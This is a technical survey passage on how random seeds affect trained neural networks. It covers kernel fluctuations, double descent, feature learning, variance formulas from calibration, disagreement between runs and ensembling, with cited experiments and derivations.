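Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in real networks in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with five hidden layers to tell odd digits from even, using 10,000 MNIST images, each reduced to ten numbers. They ran 20 seeds for every network size. The average test error of single networks peaked sharply at the threshold and then declined slowly. When they averaged the outputs of all 20 networks, the error was almost flat beyond the threshold, so most of the improvement from larger networks came from lower seed variance.

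They explain the slow decline by the kernel's random fluctuations, which shrink as $1/\sqrt m$. At fixed depth the number of weights $p$ grows as $m^2$, so this is $p^{-1/4}$, and the outputs should fluctuate by the same order. In classification, these fluctuations move the boundary between the classes. If the average boundary is already close to the best one, a small shift in either direction raises the test error in proportion to the square of the shift, so the extra test error should fall as $p^{-1/2}$.

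The fit to this prediction is reasonable, though not tight. Their fitted curve levels off at a test error of 5.4%, and is about 1.2 percentage points above that level at 100,000 weights and 0.5 points above it at a million. When they fitted the exponent for the gap between single and averaged networks, they got −0.42 instead of −0.5. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) reports the same decay of output variance with width in networks that learn features.

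This seems to conflict with the initial-function term, which does not shrink with width. Geiger and colleagues expect that term to be negligible in their case because training on a large dataset leaves little of $f_0$ at new inputs. They also checked that subtracting the initial output did not change the results qualitatively. The initial function accounts for almost none of the seed variance here but nearly all of it in the one-example calculation above, so which source matters more depends on the dataset.

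Averaging also made small networks competitive with large ones. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the threshold was 24 to 28 channels per layer. Single networks with 40 to 64 channels classified 67% to 72% of test images correctly, and averaging the outputs of 20 such networks raised this to 80.5% to 80.7%. The widest single networks reached slightly under 77.5%. Geiger and colleagues recommend training several networks slightly wider than the threshold and averaging their outputs. At the threshold itself, the variance is too large for averaging to help much.

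Later work has found the same peak in other settings. *Double descent* (2025) studies networks that represent the states of quantum systems. The spread of their training loss across seeds fell steadily with size, but the spread of their test loss peaked near the threshold. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026), the test loss of single convolutional networks peaked at the threshold, while that of an ensemble sampled by a noisy form of gradient descent had no pronounced peak. However, the ensemble's loss stayed near $\log 10$, the loss from guessing uniformly among ten classes. It did better than the single networks at the peak because it avoided confident mistakes.

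### Which randomness causes the peak

The result of a training run depends on the seed, on which examples happened to be in the training set, and on any errors in their labels. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, separated the variance from these sources. The usual method fixes one source and attributes the remaining variance to the others, so its answer depends on which source is fixed first. Brady Neal and colleagues had fixed the data and called the remaining variance, which peaks at the threshold, "variance due to optimization". Adlam and Pennington point out that fixing the seed instead would attribute the same peak to the data.

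The ambiguity comes from interactions. Suppose a prediction equals $s\times t$, where the seed sets $s$ to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and the dataset independently does the same to $t$. The variance is 1. Averaging over seeds gives 0 for every dataset, and averaging over datasets gives 0 for every seed, so all the variance comes from the interaction.

Adlam and Pennington's decomposition gives every source and every combination of sources its own term. They calculated the terms exactly for a network with one hidden layer whose random input weights never change, so that training adjusts only the output weights. Its predictions come from kernel regression with no initial function, so all the variance that comes from the seed is kernel noise. The number of examples, the input dimension and the width all grow together at fixed ratios. At the threshold, where the width equals the number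 of examples, they found:

- The error of the mean prediction is finite, and it never increases as the network widens.
- The variance due to the seed alone is finite, and so is the variance due to the data alone.
- The interaction between the seed and the choice of training inputs is infinite, even when every label is correct.
- With label noise, a second infinite term appears, an interaction among all three sources. Noisy labels make the peak worse but do not cause it.

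For a fixed dataset, the seed variance includes both infinite-width terms and the finite-width one. Averaging over $k$ seeds and $l$ independent datasets divides the seed term by $k$, the data terms by $l$ and the interactions by $kl$. Averaging over either alone therefore shrinks the peak, which is consistent with the flat curve that Geiger and colleagues got from 20 seeds on one dataset. For a given amount of computation, it is usually better to add seeds in narrow networks and datasets in wide ones.

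The calculation assumes normally distributed inputs and a very simple network. The $1/m$ formulas of Kobayashi and colleagues cannot replace it near the threshold, because they assume that each seed's kernel is close to the average kernel and safely invertible, and neither holds there.

### Depth relative to width

The randomness of the kernel depends on depth as well as width. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in fully connected ReLU networks with $D$ layers of width $m$, the average of $\Theta(x,x)^2$ divided by the square of the average of $\Theta(x,x)$ grows like $e^{5D/m}$, up to constant factors. If depth and width grow in proportion, the kernel stays random however large the network becomes. The kernel also changes during training, because its average change in the first step contains the same exponential factor.

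The seed noise also depends on the variance of the starting weights, $\sigma^2/m$ for each weight. In ReLU networks, gradients shrink from layer to layer when $\sigma^2<2$ (the ordered phase) and grow when $\sigma^2>2$ (the chaotic phase). The boundary, $\sigma^2=2$, is the standard choice and the case that Hanin and Nica studied. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, derived exact limits for all three cases. In the ordered phase, the kernel becomes deterministic. For the other two cases, the table gives the standard deviation of $\Theta(x,x)$ over seeds divided by its mean, calculated from their formulas.

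| Depth / width | Example | Chaotic phase | Boundary, input dimension equal to width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 layers of 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 10 layers of 100 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 50 layers of 100 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 100 layers of 100 | 7.4 | 4.7 |

Measurements on networks of width 100 to 500, with 500 random starts each, agreed closely with the theory.

These figures probably overstate the effect on predictions. If one seed's kernel were twice another's, $\hat Q$ would be the same for both, and one network would simply train twice as fast. Only changes in the relative sizes of the kernel's entries affect the final prediction, and measuring $\Theta(x,x)$ at a single input doesn't separate these from changes in overall scale.

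The networks in the table are also unusually deep for their width. Hanin and Nica note that typical convolutional networks are much wider than they are deep, and that ReLU networks are hard to train when $D/m$ is not small.

Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, had earlier tested whether the kernel stays constant in training. They trained tanh and ReLU networks of width 256 on 128 MNIST images, varying the depth and the starting variance. In the chaotic phase the kernel changed substantially, especially in deeper networks, so the linearised formulas held only for shallow ones. Near the boundary the change was moderate. In the ordered phase the kernel hardly moved at any depth, as the theory requires, but deep networks trained worst there, and most of those with 20 layers could not reach a low training loss.

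## When features are learned: seed dependence outside the linearised regime

The variance formulas in the last two sections assume that the tangent kernel hardly changes during training. It does change in standard image classifiers, and preventing this makes them much less accurate. Chizat and colleagues widened two classifier architectures seven- or eightfold and trained ordinary and linearised versions of each on CIFAR-10. For the linearised versions, they multiplied the network's output by ten million, which by their scale criterion keeps a network close to its linearisation.

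| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The linearised networks didn't fit their training images, although they had more than enough weights to do so. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to some of the kernel's eigenvalues being so small that gradient descent makes almost no progress in the corresponding directions. Part of the gap therefore comes from unfinished training. The paper also cites another group's linearised network, designed to avoid this problem, which reached 77.4% accuracy. Keeping the kernel fixed probably lowers accuracy by closer to 12 percentage points than 30.

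In a smaller experiment, Chizat and colleagues trained networks on labels from a "teacher" network with three ReLU units. With small starting weights, the hidden units turned until they pointed in the teacher's three directions. The units barely moved when the starting weights were large, as in the linearised regime, but the network still fitted the data. With 100-dimensional inputs, the test error rose with the size of the starting weights until it reached the error of the linearised model.

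### When the kernel changes

Fort and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the tangent kernel of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, and several other networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The kernel changed quickly in the first few epochs, then at a slow, steady rate until the end of training. The pattern was the same when they kept the learning rate constant, so cutting the learning rate did not cause the slowdown.

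To see whether the change mattered, they trained a network normally for some number of epochs, replaced it with its linearisation around the weights it had reached, and finished training the linearised version. Switching at epoch zero gives the kernel method of the earlier sections. Switching after three or four epochs cut the error to at most a third of the kernel method's. Switching after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs gave the same error as normal training throughout.

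Even with a tiny learning rate, ordinary training beat the linearised version, but only when the switch to linearised training came in the first few epochs. The linearised description therefore fails mostly at the beginning of training, which is also when small random differences have their largest effect.

### Copies that split off early and late

Fort and colleagues measured that effect with a method from Frankle and colleagues. They trained a parent network for some number of epochs, made copies of it, and trained the copies to the end on different random batches. Then they measured the barrier in classification error on the straight line between the final weights of two copies, whereas Kwok and colleagues measured the barrier in loss. Copies with a barrier between them are in different basins (regions of low loss).

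Copies of a network that split off at the start of training ended in different loss basins. Those that split after two or three epochs had almost no loss barrier between them. From then on, the later the split, the closer together the copies ended.

A linearised network could not behave like the early copies. If the output is linear in the weights, the output at any point on the line between two weight settings is a weighted average of their two outputs. An image that both copies classify correctly is therefore classified correctly all along the line. Under squared loss the copies would even reach the same weights, because training ends at the solution nearest the starting weights, whichever random batches it uses. A large barrier between the copies is direct evidence that training has left the region where one linearisation is accurate.

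The copies share every starting weight, so the barrier also shows that the basin depends on the batches in the first epochs as well as on the initialisation. In the linearised theory, by contrast, the initialisation alone determines the final function.

Copies of a network in the same basin can still make different predictions. Fort and colleagues counted the test images on which two copies gave different labels and divided by the number expected if their mistakes were independent. For two networks that each misclassify 8% of images in ten classes, the expected number is about 15% of the images. The ratio was lower for copies from the same basin than for copies from different basins, but still well above zero.

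Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found that such a basin is also wide in many directions. The final weights of more than 300 copies of one small network spread out in about as many independent directions as the number of copies allowed. It is not settled why late copies end up connected. Yunis argues that the common theoretical explanations fail and proposes one based on how the singular values of the weight matrices evolve.

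### Dividing by the width instead of its square root

Networks can learn features at infinite width too, if their output has a different scale. Take the ReLU network with one hidden layer from the earlier sections, but divide its output by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$:

$$f(x)=\frac{\sqrt2}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\max(u_j\cdot x,0).$$

Three things change:

1. The sum of $m$ random terms has a typical size of $\sqrt m$, so dividing by $m$ leaves an initial output of about $1/\sqrt m$.
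2. The tangent kernel becomes $m$ times smaller, and training would be $m$ times slower. Raising the learning rate by a factor of $m$ restores the speed.
3. Each weight's gradient is $\sqrt m$ times smaller than before and the learning rate is $m$ times larger, so each unit moves $\sqrt m$ times further. It used to move by about $1/\sqrt m$. Now it moves by about 1, which is comparable to its starting size.

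| At width 10,000 | Divide by $\sqrt m$ | Divide by $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Typical initial output | 1 | 0.01 |
| Typical movement of a unit's weights | 0.01 | 1 |
| Change in the kernel during training | Shrinks to zero with width | Stays substantial at any width |
| Seed variance in the infinite-width limit | The initial-function term | Zero |

The last row follows from the others. The initial function vanishes as the network widens. The kernel changes during training, but it is an average over many units, so at infinite width it changes the same way for every seed. All seeds then reach the same function, even though the hidden units have learned features.

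Researchers call this the mean-field limit. The maximal update parameterisation (μP) extends it to deep networks by setting each layer's scale and learning rate so that the signals inside the network change by an amount that doesn't shrink with width. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes the choice between the two regimes as depending on how starting scale, learning rate and width relate. In Chizat and colleagues' experiments with the three-unit teacher, the test error grew with width under the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling and stayed close to zero under $1/m$.

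### The variance that remains at finite width

Real networks have finite width, so some seed variance remains. In *Dynamics of finite width Kernel and prediction fluctuations*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024) calculated this variance for networks that learn features and found that it falls as $1/m$ with width $m$. Their output scale includes a constant $\gamma$. A small $\gamma$ gives linearised training, and a large one makes the features change a lot.

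The linearised case is simple enough to do by hand. Subtract the initial output, and train on a single example with target 1. After time $t$ the error is $e^{-\Theta t}$, where $\Theta$ is the seed's own kernel value at the example. Seeds with a slightly larger $\Theta$ learn slightly faster, and the variance of the error is about

$$t^2e^{-2\bar\Theta t}\,\mathrm{Var}(\Theta),$$

where $\bar\Theta$ is the average kernel value. For the ReLU network with the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling at width 100, $\bar\Theta$ is 2 and the variance of $\Theta$ is 0.12. The standard deviation of the error peaks at 0.064, at the moment when the average error has fallen to 0.37. It then returns to zero as every seed fits the example. At a test input the variance does not return to zero.

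Bordelon and Pehlevan compared their calculation with 1,000 tanh networks of width 256, each trained on one example. At a test input 60° away, the variance grew during training but ended lower when $\gamma$ was larger. They attribute the reduction to feedback between the error and the kernel. If a seed's kernel starts too small, its error stays large for longer, which makes the kernel grow more.

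The feedback can be calculated exactly in the two-weight network $f(x)=aux$, trained by gradient flow from $u=0$ on the input 1 with target 1. The kernel is $a^2+u^2$, and because $a^2-u^2$ stays constant during training, a kernel that starts at $\Theta_0$ ends at $\sqrt{\Theta_0^2+4}$. If $\Theta_0$ differs by 10% between two seeds, the final kernels differ by 8% when $\Theta_0$ is around 4, but by less than 0.2% when it is around 0.25, because the target then determines almost all of the final kernel.

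Feature learning does not always reduce the noise. In a linear network with four layers of weights, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that it produced a higher peak in the variance of the training error, although the kernel's variance relative to its average still fell. In a two-layer linear network, the variance of the training error grew in proportion to $n/m$, and the leading-order formula failed once $n$ was comparable to $m$, as is normal for an image classifier with 50,000 examples and a few hundred channels. Bordelon and Pehlevan describe their derivation as having a physicist's level of rigour.

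Their most realistic test used six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with eight seeds at each width. Wider networks had lower seed variance at equal training accuracy, but higher variance after equal training time because they learned faster. In networks with 64 channels, raising $\gamma$ lowered the variance of the outputs and hardly changed the accuracy.

Narrow networks also learned more slowly than wide ones even after their predictions were averaged over seeds, so an ensemble of narrow networks is not equivalent to a wide network. Bordelon and Pehlevan report that later tests included convolutional networks and transformers on larger datasets such as ImageNet. After long training, the loss approached its wide limit more slowly than $1/m$. If the gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, for example, halving it requires quadrupling the width instead of doubling it.

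### When the start decides which features form

The mean-field argument relies on having so many units that the randomness in their initial weights averages out. In a narrow network, a few units that happen to start with favourable weights can determine what the network learns.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, followed this process unit by unit in networks with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units. The networks add two numbers modulo 23, so 20 + 5 gives 2. The features they learn are cosine waves. After training, each unit's input weights, listed by the number they respond to, form a clean wave with one of eleven possible frequencies, and its output weights have the same frequency.

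Before training, each unit's weights are random numbers, which one can always write as a sum of waves at all eleven frequencies, each with a random size and phase. He, Wang and colleagues analysed what happens next for small starting weights and units that square their input:

1. Early in training, the units hardly affect each other, and the frequencies inside one unit grow separately.
2. A frequency grows fastest when it is already large and when its input and output phases match. Training also pulls the phases into alignment.
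3. The growth speeds up as the wave gets larger, so the frequency with the best start pulls away and dominates the unit.

A simplified version shows how much a small lead can matter. Suppose the size $g$ of a wave grows at the rate $dg/dt=g^2$, and that two waves start at 1 and 0.9. When the first reaches 100, the second has only reached about 8. Multiplying both starting sizes by 0.001 makes the growth take about 1,000 times longer, but the first wave still outgrows the second. Starting with small weights, or even with zero output, therefore removes the initial function but not this kind of seed dependence.

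At width 512, the seed determines which unit learns which frequency, but the whole network learns every frequency, with about 47 units for each. If each unit picked a frequency independently and with equal probability, the chance that any frequency would be missing is below $10^{-20}$. Under the same assumption, a network with 20 units would on average miss between one and two frequencies, and the seed would determine which. He, Wang and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of units, using fewer frequencies leaves a smaller gap between the output for the right answer and the outputs for wrong ones.

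Networks that learn different features can also make the same predictions. The main experiments trained on all 529 possible sums, so they left no new inputs on which seeds could disagree. In a separate run with three quarters of the sums and strong weight decay, the network first memorised its examples and did worse than chance on the rest, then slowly approached perfect accuracy on all the sums. Seeds that reach perfect accuracy agree on every input, however they distribute the frequencies.

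On some tasks, a small network's initial weights affect whether it learns at all. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) describes training a network on a parity task, deciding whether an odd number of 5 particular bits are on in a 50-bit input. The network had 100 hidden units, each starting with only two nonzero input weights. After training, the experimenters kept the five units with the largest weights, reset their weights to the starting values and trained those five alone. These five units learned the task quickly, but most sets of five units with fresh random weights did not.

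Width helps here because each additional unit is another chance of a good initialisation. Suppose, for illustration, that a unit gets a head start only if both of its nonzero weights fall on relevant bits. The chance of this is 10 in 1,225, or about 0.8%. A network with 100 units has at least one such unit for 56% of seeds, and a network with 1,000 units has one for more than 99.9%.

### Why large steps cannot settle in sharp minima

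Gradient descent with finite steps can settle at only some perfect fits, whereas gradient flow can stop at any of them. The learning-rate limit for the linearised network also applies near a minimum, with the curvature in place of the kernel's eigenvalue. If the curvature in some direction is above $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the weights move away from the minimum. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, apply this condition to overparameterised networks, where it concerns only the curved directions and not the flat ones along the zero-loss surface.

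Chemnitz and colleagues also use the two-weight network, whose perfect fits lie on the curve $au=1$. With the squared loss used here, the curvature at a perfect fit is $a^2+u^2$, and training with a learning rate of 0.5 can settle only at fits where this is below 4. They start at $a=2.5$, $u=0.41$, where the output is 1.025 and a perfect fit is very close. But the curvature there is about 6.4, so each step overshoots by more than the last. The error goes from 0.025 to −0.055, 0.12, −0.27 and 0.58 before the weights leave the area.

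| | Final $a$ | Final $u$ | Curvature | $a^2-u^2$ (6.08 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 2.498 | 0.400 | 6.40 | 6.08 |
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.5 | about −1 | about −1 | 2.0 | about 0 |

Gradient flow preserves $a^2-u^2$, but each finite gradient descent step multiplies it by $1-\eta^2e^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $e$ is the current error. Because the step size is squared, small steps erase the initial value slowly. Here the errors became large, and the run retained almost no information about its start except the side on which it landed.

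For squared loss, the largest curvature at a perfect fit equals the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel on the training inputs. If the starting kernel has an eigenvalue above $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the network cannot converge with that kernel. Either training diverges or the kernel shrinks, and if it shrinks, the linearisation at the start no longer describes the network. Fort and colleagues cite a proof that infinitely wide networks trained above this limit can do better than their kernel.

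Chemnitz and colleagues also describe numerical work in which gradient descent on practical networks typically ends with a curvature of about $2/\eta$, known as the edge of stability. The learning rate then limits which minima any seed can reach. Training at this edge need not make the outcome more random. When Bordelon and Pehlevan trained two-layer networks of width 500 on one example with large steps, the kernel rose to $2/\eta$ and oscillated around it, while the variance across seeds fell.

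Das and colleagues estimate that the influence of the starting weights' scale fades similarly slowly under plain SGD, at a pace set by the sum of $\eta^2/b$ over all steps, where $b$ is the batch size. In their 5,000-epoch run at a low learning rate, which hardly narrowed the accuracy gap between starting scales, the sum reached only about 0.012. With batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, it reached about 4.7, and the gap was 9.7 percentage points, compared with 22.8 at a tenth of that learning rate. They offer the formula as a guide because they derived it for much simpler networks.

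### How much of the kernel picture survives

The theorems about wide networks still hold under their assumptions, which are a very large width with $1/\sqrt m$ scaling and a small learning rate. The networks that Lee and colleagues found to follow their linearisations came close to these conditions. Fort and colleagues trained ResNet-20 with a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum, so the two sets of results are compatible. Fort and colleagues' data also partly support the kernel picture, because after the first few epochs, a linearisation around the current weights predicted the rest of training well, provided the learning rate was low.

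Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) present a more direct challenge in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*. They drew 1,000 data points with 15 input coordinates from a Gaussian process whose covariance is the tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer. They trained networks of width 10,000 on two thirds of the points and compared their predictions on the other third with those of kernel regression. Each figure is the root-mean-square error on new points, averaged over 50 trials.

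| Method | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| Tangent kernel (three versions) | 0.063–0.081 | 0.063–0.084 |
| Initial-output kernel | 0.063 | 0.064 |

If a wide trained network were equivalent to kernel regression, the first two rows would match, but they differ by a factor of two to three. Liu, Tai and colleagues also report that a second hidden layer improved the network by about 7% but did not improve any of the kernels, and that the initial-output kernel, although it describes untrained networks, did as well as the tangent kernel.

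The last two points are weak. The data came from a kernel with one hidden layer, so there was no reason for deeper kernels to do better. And regression with the initial-output kernel does learn from the data, because it corresponds to training the last layer only.

The gap in the first row is a stronger objection, and seed variance should be too small to explain it. Kernel regression gives the average over seeds, while each trained network also carries a leftover from its initial function, but the theory limits how large that leftover can be. The data are random draws with the tangent kernel as covariance, so the kernel's squared error, about 0.004, estimates the variance of the modified ensembles described earlier. Ordinary seed variance is never larger than that variance. A fully trained network that matches the kernel should therefore have an error of at most about $\sqrt{0.004+0.004}=0.09$,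 which is less than half the measured 0.207.

Most of the gap must therefore come from something other than the initial function. The kernel may have changed during training, or the networks may not have finished fitting the data. Liu, Tai and colleagues trained for 3,000 or 6,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.002 and do not report the training error. An unfinished fit is quite possible, because the smallest eigenvalues of the kernel on hundreds of points can be tiny. Reporting the training error, and repeating the experiment with networks whose initial output is zero, would separate these explanations.

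## What repeated training runs show in practical networks

The formulas in the earlier sections do not apply precisely to most practical networks, which are too narrow and are trained with steps that are too large. The alternative is to train the same network many times and compare the results.

### Lucky seeds

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 from 10,000 seeds. Each seed set the starting weights, the data order and the other random choices together. Accuracy averaged 90.02% (standard deviation 0.23 percentage points) and ranged from 89.01% for the worst seed to 90.83% for the best. Picard points out that a gain of this size is often enough to get a paper published, and that researchers who keep adjusting a model may be picking a lucky seed without knowing it.

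The gap of 1.82 points can arise without exceptional seeds, because the highest and lowest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution lie on average about 7.7 standard deviations apart, which is 1.8 points here. Longer training raised the average accuracy over 500 seeds to 90.70% but left the standard deviation at 0.20 points. Picard also fine-tuned three pretrained networks on ImageNet, with 50 seeds each, and found standard deviations of about 0.1 points. These figures probably understate the effect of the seed, because all runs of a given network started from the same weights except in the last layer.

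A network that scores well with one seed may be better in general, or it may only do well on those particular test images. To distinguish the two, Jordan used the 60,000 CIFAR-10 runs described in the first section, which also varied the whole seed, and split the 10,000 test images into two halves. After 64 epochs of training, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. After only 4 epochs, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other.

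Jordan explains the result by how the errors on different images relate. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the fraction of runs that get test image $i$ wrong, and let $N$ be the number of test images. If getting one image wrong makes a run no more or less likely to get another wrong, the variance of the test error over runs is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

For the 64-epoch runs, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Jordan estimates from the small excess that the runs would differ by a standard deviation of only 0.03 points on an unlimited supply of test images. For the 4-epoch runs, the predicted value was 0.22 and the measured value was 0.56, so most of the spread came from real differences in quality between the runs.

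### From calibration to a formula

Runs of equal quality still make different mistakes, and Jordan showed that the amount of variation follows from a property called class-wise calibration. A training procedure has this property if, among the images that 30% of runs label "cat", 30% are cats, and likewise for every other class and percentage. Jiang and colleagues found in 2021 that ordinary networks approximately satisfy it, though nobody has fully explained why.

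With two classes, calibration fixes the variance of the test error almost completely. If $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average error rate, the variance over runs is about

$$\frac{\bar\varepsilon}{2N}.$$

The argument is short:

1. Suppose a fraction $q$ of runs puts an image in class 1. By calibration, the image really belongs to class 1 with probability $q$.
2. If it does, a fraction $1-q$ of runs is wrong. If it doesn't, a fraction $q$ is wrong. The expected error rate on the image is therefore $q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q)$.
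3. In both cases, the variance over runs of the error on this image is $q(1-q)$, which is half the expected error rate.
4. Adding up $N$ images with independent errors and dividing by $N^2$ gives the formula.

Jordan's full version has another term for real differences in quality between runs, which is negligible for fully trained networks.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, and every run classifies 800 of them correctly. For each of the other 200, 80% of runs answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog". Calibration implies that 160 of the 200 are cats and 40 are dogs. On average, a run gets $0.2\times160+0.8\times40=64$ images wrong, an error rate of 6.4%. Each of the 200 images contributes $0.8\times0.2=0.16$ to the variance of the number of errors, so the variance is 32 and the standard deviation is 5.7 images, or 0.57 percentage points. The formula gives the same answer,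 since $\sqrt{0.064/2000}=0.0057$.

Two runs disagree on each of the 200 images with probability $2\times0.8\times0.2=0.32$, or on 64 images on average. Their disagreement thus equals their error rate, a pattern Jiang and colleagues also measured in real networks. In this example, accuracy varies by about half a point between runs, while one image in sixteen gets a different label.

Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class problems from CIFAR-10, and it fit very closely ($R^2=0.996$). The usual binomial formula, $\bar\varepsilon(1-\bar\varepsilon)/N$, treats every image as equally hard and gives a larger spread, 7.7 images instead of 5.7 in the example. With more than two classes, calibration implies only a lower bound on the variance, but the two-class formula still seems to be a fair guide. For an error rate of 10% on 10,000 images, it gives a spread of 0.22 percentage points, and Picard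 measured 0.23. Most of the spread in Picard's runs was probably due to chance, although Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

The training recipe can affect how much networks trained from different seeds vary in quality. Jordan trained 1,000 networks at each of several learning rates. A rate of 0.5 gave both the highest average accuracy and the smallest spread. Doubling it raised the standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 percentage points, but the estimated variance in true quality rose fivefold. Removing data augmentation and removing 80% of the training images each cut accuracy to about 87.5%, but the runs without augmentation had more than 3.5 times the variance of the runs with fewer images.

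### How often two runs disagree, and why

Summers and Dinneen measured disagreement between runs by varying one source of randomness at a time. For each source, they trained a 14-layer image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of about 90%.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Images on which two runs disagree | Accuracy gained by averaging two runs (points) |
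|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% | 1.81 |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.83 |
| GPU arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% | 1.76 |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% | 1.82 |

Two networks with 90% accuracy would disagree on about 19% of images if their mistakes were independent, so these runs shared many of their mistakes but far from all. The contrast between stable accuracy and unstable predictions was even greater on ImageNet. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points across 20 runs of an 18-layer network with every source of randomness varied together, yet two runs gave different labels to 20.7% of the images.

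The rows of the table are almost identical. If the four sources acted independently, their variances would add up, and varying all of them would give a standard deviation of 0.47 points instead of 0.26. Training seems to amplify any difference, however small, until the runs vary by about the same amount. For the last row, Summers and Dinneen picked one weight in the first layer at random and moved it to the next number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, a change of around $5\times10^{-10}$. In one pair of runs, the accuracies differed by 0.18 points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. By the end of training, both networks were about 90% accurate. Jordan repeated this experiment and confirmed the result, but found that it depends on how long training lasts.

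This amplification needs at least one hidden layer. When Summers and Dinneen made the same one-bit change to linear classifiers, no test predictions changed. With one fully connected hidden layer, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.28 points.

The one-bit result is hard to reconcile with the linearised theory, in which the trained function depends smoothly on the initial function $f_0$, so changing the tenth decimal place of one weight would change the predictions by a similarly tiny amount. In a practical classifier, most of the disagreement between seeds can therefore come from instability during training rather than from any influence of $f_0$ that remains after training. The experiment doesn't rule out such an influence, because when every source of randomness produces the same maximum disagreement, comparing the sources can't separate their effects.

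Summers and Dinneen also kept training identical for a number of epochs before letting the random choices differ. When runs were identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs, their final accuracies still varied nearly as much as when they differed from the start. This is consistent with the previous section's finding that the first few epochs settle which basin a network ends in, because networks in the same basin can still disagree on individual images. By Jordan's analysis, such disagreement is enough to make test accuracy vary.

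Other studies disagree on whether the starting weights or the data order matters more. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, varied the two separately and found that the starting weights mattered more, although the data order added more randomness at higher learning rates. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* found that fixing the starting weights reduced disagreement between runs, while fixing the data order did not. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the data order mattered more. The learning rate may explain part of the conflict. Smaller steps amplify differences between runs less, so the size of the original difference can matter more, and changing the starting weights creates a much larger original difference than changing the data order.

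In their main experiments, Fort and colleagues compared networks from different seeds with snapshots of a single training run. The weights of two separately trained networks were nearly perpendicular, but this is weak evidence that the networks differ, because any two random directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The predictions are better evidence. Snapshots from one run, and networks sampled from the region around one solution, agreed far more in their predictions than networks from separate runs did. The differences grew on unfamiliar images. On photographs of house numbers, which the networks had not trained on, a standard measure of the difference between predicted probabilities was 0.384 for separate runs and 0.153 for snapshots of one run.

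### Averaging to make predictions repeatable

Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces disagreement between runs but requires more training. Summers and Dinneen found that two single networks disagreed on 10.7% of images, two ensembles of five networks each on 4.1%, and two ensembles of twenty on 2.0%. They also found methods that need no extra training. Averaging the predictions of five snapshots from one run, with the learning rate raised and lowered in cycles, cut the disagreement to 6.1%. Averaging a single network's predictions over flipped and shifted versions of each test image cut it to 6.9%. Combining the two methods cut it to 4.6%.

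The number of networks can also be chosen to guarantee a given level of agreement. Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, were concerned with medical statistics, where an analyst who dislikes a result could change the seed, run the analysis again and report the version with a significant effect. They call a method stable if two seeds give predictions at least $\epsilon$ apart with probability at most $\delta$. Their method trains $V$ networks, each with its own seed and its own random subset of the data, and averages them. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, the average is stable at $k$ test points when

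$$V\ge\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\Big(4v^2+\tfrac23\epsilon\Big),$$

where $v^2$ is the largest variance of a single network's prediction over seeds and subsets. This variance is never more than $1/4$. For one test point and $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$, the worst case is $299.6\times1.067\approx320$ networks. Williams and Schuler used this number in a test with small networks of 20 hidden units and 100 training examples. They expect far fewer to be enough in practice.

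### Are two runs the same network with its units reordered?

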